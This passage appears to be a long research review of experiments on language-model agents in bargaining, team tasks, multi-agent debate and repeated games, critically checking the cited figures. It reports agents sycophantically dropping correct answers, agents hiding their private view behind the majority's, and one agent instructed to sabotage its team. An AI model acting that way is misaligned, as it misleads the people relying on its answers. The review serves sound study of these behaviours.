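The control experiment, which used only the emotion's name, largely removes this worry about the deal rate. Averaged over seller emotions, angry buyers agreed in 0.4% of talks, neutral buyers in 15.2% and happy buyers in 28.9%, almost exactly as before. But Luca and colleagues published only deal rates for the control, so the discounts may still depend on the misplaced wording.

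The control also gives a rough idea of the noise. When both agents were neutral, the two versions used the same prompts, yet the deal rate was 16.4% in one and 18.7% in the other. Differences of two or three points between individual pairs are therefore weak evidence of an effect.

It is also unclear what the experiment's human check measured. In the main text, the researchers report that people's judgments matched the intended emotion in 72% to 86% of cases. A table in the appendix gives nearly the same range but labels it as agreement with the judge model on whether a buyer had accepted, rejected or kept negotiating. If the label is correct, the judge was often wrong and the paper has no evidence that people could recognise the emotions. The angry buyers made very few deals, which suggests that the judge rarely mistook a refusal for a deal, though it may have missed some real deals.

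### Emotions as social information

Luca and colleagues based their instructions on psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information. In this theory, the emotions people express influence others because they can prompt both inferences and emotional reactions. A seller may infer from a buyer's anger that the buyer is close to leaving, and so lower the price, but may also take offence and refuse to help. A buyer's happiness can suggest that the buyer is already satisfied, which gives the seller less reason to concede, but it can also make the seller like the buyer more.

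The theory is about how the other party responds, so it doesn't cover the largest effect in the experiment, which was that the angry buyers themselves refused to buy.

The sellers' concessions partly fit the theory. Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, and more slowly for happy buyers, by about 4.5% of the retail price per round. We would expect this if sellers treated anger as a threat to leave and happiness as a sign of satisfaction. But in completed deals, happy buyers paid slightly less than neutral ones, and angry buyers got no discount despite the faster concessions.

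Another limitation of these rates is that they mostly reflect price cuts on expensive goods. Each rate is roughly the average cut in dollars divided by about $1.5 million, regardless of the product, so a $100,000 cut on a house counts far more than halving the price of a grocery item.

The experiment can't show whether sellers would walk away from a rude buyer, because only buyers could end the talks. The neutral buyers' response to different sellers is a better test. They bought from neutral sellers in 16.4% of talks, from angry sellers in 7.6% and from happy sellers in 13.5%. With only the emotion's name in the prompt, the rates were 18.7%, 8.6% and 12.0%. Angry sellers made about half as many sales as neutral ones, as the theory would predict if buyers took offence. But happy sellers also seem to have made fewer sales than neutral ones, which is hard to explain if friendliness makes a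 buyer more willing to agree.

A simpler explanation may be that the buyers preferred lower prices. Across all buyers, the average discount was 16% with neutral sellers, 9.6% with happy sellers and 7.8% with angry ones. Surprised sellers gave the largest discount, 17.5%, and sold to neutral buyers most often, in 27% of talks.

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment on people by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. An AI seller that can't leave the conversation is also in a weak position, so the design gave angry buyers a good chance to profit. But the buyers failed because they wouldn't accept the lower prices.

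### Agreeable and disagreeable agents

Some personality prompts produce even larger differences than emotions do. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) reports that highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95% of simulated job-offer talks, while disagreeable ones never did. Keluskar and colleagues also found a deal rate close to zero for disagreeable GPT-4o agents.

Agreeable agents may get worse terms. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares language models with people in disputes between buyers and sellers. Higher agreeableness predicted lower scores for the models. Among people, no personality trait was significantly related to the score, so experiments with language models may exaggerate how much personality matters in human bargaining.

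*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) used a similar dispute, in which a buyer wanted a refund and the seller wanted the buyer to remove a negative review. Only the buyer had an assigned personality. Highly agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund and reached an agreement in 20% of talks. Disagreeable buyers mostly gave up less than 10% and never reached an agreement.

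The researchers don't name the model or say how many negotiations they ran. All their agreement rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests they may have run only ten per condition. If so, the result would be two agreements versus none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Han and colleagues also gave agents with these personalities a cooperative task, in which two agents with opposite rankings had to agree on an order for rescuing five artworks from a fire. Agreeable agents succeeded in 90% of cases and disagreeable ones in 70%. Both rates were 70 percentage points higher than in the earlier task, a larger difference than the 20 points between the personalities in each task.

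The agents' language hardly changed between the tasks. Agreeable agents scored about 10 on a measure of positive emotional wording in both, and disagreeable agents scored below 5. Yet the agreeable agents often failed in the refund dispute and often succeeded with the artworks.

Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, also found that personality mattered less than other instructions. Their agents' success rate was 50–80% lower without an explicit instruction to cooperate. Agreeableness had a marginal influence, and the other traits had no systematic effect. The study appeared as a one-page abstract that doesn't report the models or sample sizes, so it is hard to say why agreeableness mattered so much less than in the job-offer talks. The explicit instruction probably had a larger effect because it changes an agent's goal as well as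 its manner.

### Selfish agents that exchange only offers

A personality prompt can change the outcome even when the agents don't converse. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The proposer could split €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. The prompts described the agents at five levels of selfishness.

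Equal offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. When people played the same game, the decline was smaller, from 90% among those who scored lowest for this trait on a questionnaire to 34% among those who scored highest. No tone reached the other player, so the prompt changed only the proposer's decision. The least selfish agents were also given a description that put fairness above personal gain, which came close to an instruction to make an equal offer.

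Selfishness had a much weaker effect on agents that had to respond to the €8 offer. They accepted 69% of the time at the least selfish level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the most selfish, so an unpleasant personality doesn't always lead to fewer deals. Five models accepted every time. A selfish agent has a good reason to take €8 over nothing, whereas an angry one may treat refusal as the natural response.

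The selfish offer was also profitable. Keeping €32 of the €40 earns a proposer more on average than an equal split if the other player accepts more than 62.5% of the time, and these agents accepted about 80% of the time. If they accepted every equal split, a selfish proposer would average about €26 instead of €20, but the two players' combined average would fall from €40 to about €32.

### Changing the words but not the offers

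Luca and colleagues showed that changing only the name of an emotion in the instructions can greatly alter the deal rate, which the tournament could not show. It is not known how much of that difference came from tone rather than from the agents' offers and decisions.

Vaccaro and Curhan propose assigning warmth and dominance to both sides at many levels and testing every combination. This could show, for example, whether warm agents do better against other warm agents or cold ones. The agents could still change their offers along with their tone. Vaccaro and Curhan also caution that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the results may depend on the model.

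A test of tone alone would keep the offers fixed. For example, a seller could present the same prices ($1,000, $950 and $920) in an angry, neutral or warm tone to a buyer with no assigned emotion.

None of these experiments varied the wording of an offer while keeping the offer itself fixed. Ferraz and colleagues fixed the offer but varied the personality of the agent that received it. In a separate test, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 accept or refuse fixed offers of every amount from 0 to 10 units, with 20 trials for each. It accepted nearly every amount above zero in the standard ultimatum game, but often refused small amounts in a version with one extra turn, although refusing still left it with nothing. Repeating this test with polite and insulting versions of each offer would show how much the wording affects whether GPT-4 accepts.

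## Hostile and agreeable teams: when tone changes the result

The bargaining experiments don't show whether an unpleasant personality also hurts agents that share a goal. Keluskar and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same personalities in coding, research and bargaining tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 or DeepSeek V3.1, all models from 2024 and 2025. Harsh prompts prevented almost all deals in bargaining, but their effect on teamwork varied by task and model.

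### The same personality in three tasks

The tasks came from MultiAgentBench, a public set of tests for groups of agents. In coding, three agents had up to five rounds of planning, discussion and programming to build a game in a shared file. One wrote the first version, another revised it and the third optimised it. In research, five agents read the introduction to a topic and had to develop a new idea. A language model counted the milestones each team reached. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over consumer products, 100 times per condition.

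The harsh adjectives came from level 2 of a nine-level intensity scale. The main experiments also used level 8, the friendly counterpart. Every agent in a group had the same personality.

The prompts clearly changed how the coding teams spoke. Out of every 100 classified acts, GPT-4o teams with no assigned personality produced 15 questions, 29 suggestions, 56 acknowledgments and almost no disagreements. With the harsh adjectives, they produced 10 questions, 39 suggestions, 7 acknowledgments and 45 disagreements (the total is 101 because of rounding). The share of acts other than acknowledgments, φ, rose from 0.44 to 0.93. It also rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for Grok-3, from 0.77 to 0.93 for Claude and from 0.68 to 0.95 for DeepSeek.

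GPT-4o-mini labeled the disagreement and acknowledgment. A model from a different family agreed with 94% of its disagreement labels and 90% of its acknowledgment labels, so the shift is unlikely to come from how one model assigns labels.

The table shows the average number of milestones with no personality, with the harsh adjectives and with the milder description (direct, candid and sceptical of consensus).

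| Model | Coding, none | Coding, harsh | Coding, milder | Research, none | Research, harsh | Research, milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

In coding, only Grok-3 had a statistically significant drop under the harsh adjectives. In research, GPT-4o teams lost two-thirds of their milestones, DeepSeek teams lost 40%, Grok-3 teams lost 30%, and Claude teams lost none.

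In bargaining, the harsh adjectives reduced the agreement rate from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o and from 18% to zero for DeepSeek. Claude's rate also fell to zero, from a baseline of 40% in one of the paper's tables and 31% in another. Grok-3 reached no deals under any prompt, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of personality.

Friendly adjectives raised agreement in bargaining to 71% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude. DeepSeek's rate rose only to 26%, and the margins of error overlap. The same adjectives had no reliable effect on coding or research. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that training has already made these models so cooperative that a prompt can add little. That may explain the coding and research results, but it doesn't fit the bargaining results for GPT-4o and Claude.

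### Does code protect a team from its own hostility?

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and research to the form of the result. A program has to follow the rules of its language and meet a specification, which limits how much a bad discussion can spoil it. A research idea is free text, so a poor discussion leads directly to a poor idea. In bargaining, a deal requires an agent to accept an offer, which a disagreeable agent may be unwilling to do.

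This explanation fits GPT-4o well, since its teams lost 14% of their milestones in coding and 66% in research. It fits the other models less well. Grok-3 teams lost 23% in coding and only slightly more, 30%, in research. DeepSeek teams lost 27% in coding and 40% in research, though the coding loss falls to 18% with the lower baseline that appears elsewhere in the paper. Claude teams lost nothing in either task, so their results can't show whether working in code limits the damage.

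The coding results are also less certain than the research results. Each research condition had 30 runs, but each coding condition had only about ten, judging from the averages and spreads reported for code quality. With so few runs, a team could complete a fifth fewer milestones without the difference being statistically significant. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about a third of a standard deviation to a loss of almost one and a half.

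Code quality scores did not fall either, but they were already very low. Before anyone became hostile, every GPT-4o team had the lowest possible score for overall quality, 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The coding and research tasks differed in team structure as well as in the form of the result. The coding teams had three members with separate jobs, so each could do its own part even while hostile to the others. The research teams had five members who had to agree on one idea. Giving both tasks the same team size and division of labour would show whether the constraints of code matter.

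Hostile wording poorly predicted how much a team's performance fell. In the coding tasks, the share of Claude's message segments with hostile markers rose from 12% to 43%. One Claude agent called another an "incompetent fool", but Claude's teams reached as many milestones as before. GPT-4o used no hostile language, yet the performance of its research teams fell the most.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from a lack of acknowledgment, because a team that rarely accepts proposals can't build on them. But Claude's coding teams also gave few acknowledgments, 7 per 100 acts, down from 23, without reaching fewer milestones. Across all coding runs, the correlation between φ and milestones was only −0.19, so φ accounted for less than 4% of the variation in milestones.

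### Milder wording and an order never to accept

GPT-4o regained most of its research milestones under the milder description, so the harsh adjectives caused much of the loss. DeepSeek and Grok-3 barely recovered. In bargaining, the other models followed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Under the milder description, Claude reached agreement 10% of the time and DeepSeek 7%, well below normal but above their rates under the harsh adjectives.

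With the milder description, Grok-3's coding teams had a φ of 0.44, the same as with no personality, and produced no disagreements. Their average still fell from 14.2 milestones to 11.9, and the research teams' average fell from 17.0 to 12.4. The coding drop could be noise, given the small number of runs. If it is real, the description affected the agents' work without measurably changing how they spoke to one another.

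The researchers tested whether the bargaining agents had taken "uncooperative" as an order to refuse every deal. They told other agents to keep making proposals but never to accept one, then compared how often the two groups moved off their opening offers. GPT-4o agents moved in 63% of runs under this order and 90% with the harsh adjectives. DeepSeek agents moved more often under the order (87%) than with the adjectives (47%). Claude agents never moved under the order but moved in 36% of runs with the adjectives.

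The disagreeable agents therefore did not behave as if they had simply been told to refuse, but the control doesn't separate a hostile tone from an unwillingness to compromise.

### One critic in a cooperative team

A single critic might stop a team from settling too quickly on a bad plan. In a pilot study, Keluskar and colleagues put one disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position of an otherwise normal team. The table shows the average number of milestones.

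| Model and task | No critic | Critic first | Critic second | Critic third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

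The researchers recommend putting a critic in the lead. They say a team led by a critic can match or slightly outperform the normal team. The figures only partly support this. Teams with the critic first did better than entirely disagreeable teams in all six rows, though sometimes only slightly, but all 18 averages for teams with a critic are below those for teams without one.

In five of the 18 cases, one critic hurt results more than a team made up entirely of disagreeable agents. A Grok-3 coding team with the critic second reached 7.1 milestones, compared with 10.9 when everyone was disagreeable. Perhaps a mixed team is harder to coordinate than a uniformly disagreeable one, but the pilot is too small to rule out chance.

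Milestone scoring measures progress, so an objection takes time without raising the score unless it improves the product. Dissent is more likely to help when a question has a right answer and someone in the group knows it.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The agents then vote on a final answer, or a judge picks one. The method depends on agents keeping correct answers when others disagree. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which agents gave up correct answers under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

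In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied how readily agents gave in, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Pairs of agents running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B then answered multiple-choice questions.

Some debates began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these that did not end with every agent giving the right answer. For pairs without assigned personalities or a judge, it ranged from 55% to 86%. The name is a little misleading, because the rate also includes debates in which a correct agent kept its answer and the disagreement continued.

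Agents that abandoned correct answers also scored high for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from how sycophancy was measured. GPT-5-mini gave high scores to agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning independently, so an agent that kept its correct answer would tend to score low.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Two Qwen agents answered between 82.0% and 83.9% of commonsense questions correctly, depending on their personalities, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The largest gap, 5.9 points, was between the best and worst pairings of Llama with Qwen on a harder test. Some gap between the best and worst of dozens of pairings would appear even if personality had no effect.

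Adding a third Qwen agent, without changing any agent's conversational style, raised accuracy on the harder test from 66.6% to 72.1%. This gain is nearly as large as the biggest personality effect.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. Many of their best pairings were mixed, but Qwen and Llama did best on the commonsense questions when both were troublemakers. Liang and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea, with instructions that ranged from always agreeing to disagreeing on every point. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), they got the best results with a moderately high level of disagreement.

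### When the right answer stays in the minority

An agent can correct its team only if it speaks up and the others are willing to reconsider. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*.

Suppose most of a team has the wrong answer and a few agents have the right one. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c, called the withholding rate, and states the majority's answer instead. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability a. If it speaks up, agents that see the disagreement may reconsider. The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. While the correct group is small, each round multiplies its size by

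Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The group grows if its gains from open dissent, (1 − c)γ, exceed its losses from conformity, ca. Rearranging this gives a critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, then c* is about 0.55. The correct group grows by 16% per round if agents withhold their views 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold them 70% of the time.

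To estimate how often agents withhold dissent, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a public answer and another that they said nobody would see. They tested nine models in August and September 2026. In the main task, each agent held private clues, and only the combined clues revealed the right answer. Agents withheld dissent most when their instructions valued cohesion and least when the instructions asked for honesty. The further withholding rose above a team's critical rate, the less discussion improved accuracy.

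The researchers then controlled whether dissenters withheld their answers in four of the models. Forcing every dissenter to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making every dissenter speak up helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

Dissent helps only if agents change their minds for good reasons. Models that reason at length before answering voiced more dissent, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above the critical rate under every instruction. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, agents that reconsidered moved towards the wrong answer more often than the right one. The critical rate there was zero, so the model predicts that even complete candour would not correct a mistaken majority.

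In this experiment, the instruction to value cohesion changed which answer the agent gave, much as the harsh adjectives changed whether bargaining agents accepted an offer. It did not make the answers sound kinder, because agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue.

### How often teams agree too soon

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful debates among open models such as Llama and Mistral. It found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, so the main difference was that successful teams corrected their mistakes.

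This doesn't prove that early agreement caused the failures, since hard questions could make agents both more likely to be wrong and more likely to follow each other. An annotator that can see the outcome may also be more likely to label quick agreement premature when the answer is wrong. The researchers tried to limit this bias by hiding the outcome from the model that annotated the successful debates.

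In the same study, good evidence mattered far more than how the researchers organised the discussion. Giving agents a search tool cut failures on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning roles had no detectable effect, and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

Polite compromise can also waste knowledge a team already has. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent knew the expert ranking, and the researchers told the others which one. The teams' rankings still had 82% more error than the expert's. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024.

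In one conversation, the expert explained why a heater should stay low on the list. A teammate praised the expert's "valid points" but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, with a correlation of 0.55. Teams that deferred to the expert did better.

Pappu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five academic benchmarks. They report that teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal team that always picks the right answer if any member has it. Measured against the best single model, the teams lost much less from compromise, trailing by only 0.5 to 2 points on four of the benchmarks and by 10.5 points on the mathematics test.

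Compromise also limited the damage from sabotage. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered, because averaging everyone's views dilutes a saboteur's advice as well as an expert's.

### Longer debates and more wins for rude agents

Most of the debate studies vary how easily agents agree, without using insults. Mangold's *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025) added rudeness to debates on topics such as free museums and gambling bans. Two agents took opposite sides and tried to persuade each other. With Llama 3.1 405B, debates lasted 9.4 turns on average when both were civil and 11.8 when one was moderately abusive.

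*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the test with two more models. Heavy abuse lengthened debates by 74% with GPT-OSS-120B and by 143% with the smaller Mistral 24B. The researchers suggest that larger models are less affected by abuse. However, Llama refused so often that there were too few heavily abusive debates for a comparison, and moderate abuse lengthened debates slightly less with Mistral than with GPT-OSS. The models also come from three different companies, so they differ in many ways besides size.

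The rude agents won more often than chance, in about 60% of debates with Llama, 63% with GPT-OSS and 75% with Mistral. The abuse seems to have affected the listener, since it came from one side only. But abusive agents may also be more stubborn, which would explain both the longer debates and the extra wins. With Llama and GPT-OSS, speaking first was a bigger advantage than being rude, and the first speaker won 66% to 69% of debates.

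The topics have no agreed answers, so nobody can tell whether the extra turns were wasted. In a debate with a right answer, a delay could be worthwhile if it stopped the group from settling on a wrong one.

A dissenter can also talk a group out of a correct answer. Suppose the majority's first answer is wrong on 20% of questions. A dissenter that corrects a quarter of those mistakes raises the team's accuracy by 5 percentage points. If it also overturns 5% of the correct answers, the team loses 4 points, leaving a net gain of 1. A team that is usually right has more correct answers to lose, so even a good critic may add little. This could be one reason personality had such small effects on accuracy in the experiments by Yao and colleagues.

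A hostile critic is worth using only if that small gain justifies the longer debate. None of these studies shows that abuse corrects more mistakes than plain disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues got agents to voice more dissent just by telling them to answer honestly.

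## Promises, betrayal and trust in repeated games

Agents in a social dilemma can tell each other what they plan to do, and each must then decide whether to rely on what it is told. Game theory predicts when such promises should matter, regardless of their tone. These predictions provide a baseline for judging how language models handle promises.

### When a promise is credible

The two fishing fleets described earlier face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose one fleet promises to hold back. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) suggests two tests for such a message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out.

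The promise fails both tests. A fleet that plans to overfish also wants the other to hold back, because it then earns 5 instead of 1. A fleet whose promise is believed still earns more by breaking it. Even a listener that believes the promise does better by overfishing, so in a single round the promise should not change what either fleet does.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the fleets meet every season and each follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means holding back until the other overfishes and then overfishing forever. Let δ be the weight a fleet gives to next season's earnings relative to this season's, between 0 and 1. Cheating gains a fleet 5 − 3 = 2 now and costs it 3 − 1 = 2 in every later season. Those later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ). They are at least as large as the gain when

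δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

A fleet that gives next season at least half the weight of this one therefore does best to keep cooperating. This holds only if there is no known final season. If there is one, nothing deters cheating in that season, so both fleets cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the season before, and so on back to the first.

Permanent overfishing is also stable when the game is repeated, because neither fleet gains by holding back alone. The fleets therefore need to settle on the same plan, and talk might help them. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that offers to cut its output if its rival does the same. The offer is self-committing if both firms care enough about the future. But it isn't self-signalling, since a firm that intends to cheat would also like its rival to cut output.

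### Aumann's objection

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann used these payoffs:

| A hunter's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Rabbits | 8 | 7 |

A promise to hunt stag is self-committing here, because a hunter that expects the other to hunt stag earns 9 by doing the same and 8 by chasing rabbits. Aumann objected that the promise still conveys no information, because a hunter that plans to chase rabbits would also make it, since it earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Hunting stag also carries a large risk. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag earns at least as much on average as chasing rabbits only when 9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p), or p ≥ 7/8.

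Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness tested this in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), using three games of Aumann's type with students in Barcelona. One player sent a written signal before both chose. Players who received a signal for the cooperative option chose it 94% of the time, compared with 35% for players without messages.

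In another version, the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, both players knew it, and the share of cooperative choices after a cooperative signal fell to 52%. The payoffs were the same and the signal meant much the same thing, so it was probably less credible because it came after the choice. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders signalled cooperation 80% of the time and players defected 90% of the time.

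Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Both players sent messages at the same time. Charness reports that players announced the cooperative option 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. In a variant, the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to choose it gained nothing by lying. Players in that variant chose the cooperative option 77% of the time.

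### One-word promises between language models

Early experiments compared language-model agents that could talk with agents that couldn't. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, that collapsed if they took too much. They overused it more when they couldn't talk. Later experiments have reduced communication to a single word, made some messages dishonest, or tested whether conciliatory words lead to cooperation.

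Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in a stag hunt: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without communication, the agents never cooperated. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups of two same-family pairs, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

This game is easier than Aumann's. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), which builds on the same experiment, gives the payoffs as 10 each if all four hunt stag, 3 for anyone who hunts hare, and 0 for a stag hunter if anyone else hunts hare. An agent that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to promise stag. Choosing stag also takes much less confidence in the others than in Aumann's game, since its average payoff is higher than hare's whenever the chance that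 all three others cooperate exceeds 30%. The experiment therefore shows that the models can use a signal that no agent had a reason to fake, but not whether they would do as well with Aumann's payoffs.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested agents in a public goods game, in which agents contribute tokens to a shared pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and agents can pay to punish one another. The results depended on the multiplier.

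| Multiplier | Contributions, no talk | Contributions, talk | Average payoff, no talk | Average payoff, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

In the usual version of this game, the four players split the pot equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to its contributor at the lower multiplier and a full token at the higher one. Agents lose nothing by contributing at the higher multiplier, so they have no reason to break a promise to contribute.

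At the lower multiplier, talk raised contributions by almost half but cut payoffs by 31%, so more cooperation does not always improve the joint outcome. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Most of the fall in the average payoff probably came from punishment, because exploitation only moves tokens between agents and higher contributions increase the total.

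### Steadier play without a measure of payoff

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages make agents' behaviour less erratic. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the game would end. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, in small versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt presented the game in one of six contexts, such as business or teamwork. In half the conditions, each agent sent one sentence before every choice. The instructions warned that these messages weren't binding.

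For each model and context, the researchers averaged the cooperation rate in each round over 100 games, fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measured how far the averages differed from it. Messages significantly reduced this distance in 17 of 24 combinations. For Qwen in the neutral context, it fell from 0.37 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two other wordings of the prompt, the distance changed significantly in 15 and 13 of the 24 combinations, although one of those 13 changes was an increase.

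This measures stability rather than payoff. A pair that defects in every round is perfectly stable, but with the fishing fleets' payoffs it would earn 1 per round instead of 3.

The distance also measures smoothness more than predictability. When Lore and Heydari removed the randomness from the models' choices, all 100 games in a condition followed the same path. Yet Qwen and Granite had an even larger distance, 0.52, in most contexts without messages. This suggests that the agents moved together between cooperation and defection from one round to the next, a pattern an observer could easily predict. Messages removed nearly all of these swings, but the distance would be the same whether the agents had settled on cooperation or defection.

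### Trust as reliance at a risk

Defining trust by behaviour is more useful, because an agent can write "I trust you" and act as if it didn't. By this definition, an agent trusts another when it relies on the other's word and stands to lose if that word is false. *Persona Vectors in Games* measures this with the trust game, a standard test. One agent receives $100 and can invest any part of it with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return.

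Suppose the partner promises to return half. An agent that invests its whole $100 ends up with $150 if the partner keeps the promise and nothing if it doesn't, so investing is better on average if the chance of a kept promise is above two-thirds. Trust is warranted when the evidence supports a chance above that level, and an agent that invests despite evidence of a lower chance is gullible. An agent that is too suspicious to invest with a reliable partner forgoes a $50 gain.

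A gullible agent and a well-informed one may both invest $100, so the amount invested doesn't show whether an agent's trust is warranted. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary whether the partner deserves trust and see whether the agent changes its investment.

### A liar in the group

El Mir and colleagues added a liar to the four-player stag hunt. The liar was a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The other agents could see every earlier word, choice and payoff in the five-round game. The whole study covered 720 trials and six model families.

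Without a liar, all four agents cooperated in 77% of rounds. With one liar, the group could never succeed, but the honest agents still chose stag half the time. That average overstates how often they did so after being betrayed, because it includes the first round, when they had no reason to suspect anyone.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents choosing stag, no liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
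| Honest agents choosing stag, one liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |

By the fifth round, the liar had broken its word four times, yet over a third of honest agents still relied on it. Giving the group another chance might have been reasonable after only one betrayal.

Most of this persistence came from Qwen and Llama. In the original group, these two usually didn't switch permanently to hare after the first betrayal, and they earned 0.45 points per round on average. Mixtral and DeepSeek always switched, and earned 2.42. Qwen failed to switch permanently even in two-player games, where its only partner was the liar. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, switched in all 17 of its four-player trials but in only 8 of its 14 six-player trials.

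GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 8 of the 13 trials in one set, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had lied. This caution protected it from the liar but would undermine cooperation in an honest group.

The persistent agents may not have recognized the betrayal when they kept cooperating. El Mir and colleagues say that agents detected it within one round, but they also found that the persistent models mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their written reasoning, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude. These shares cover all the experiments, including some without a liar, so they don't give the exact rate of detection. In one fifth-round example, Qwen acknowledged that a player had repeatedly hunted hare, then suggested that the group's cooperative words might indicate "growing trust".

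Changes to the instructions could reduce cooperation as much as the liar did. In another test, which had no liar, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. All four agents cooperated in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction and in 100% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that agents became suspicious once they knew that some words were hidden. But the prompt that explained the restriction also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the other prompt left out the number of players. Either difference could have contributed to the result, so the test is stronger evidence that the prompt affects cooperation than that knowing about hidden words does.

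### Agreeable agents and exploitation

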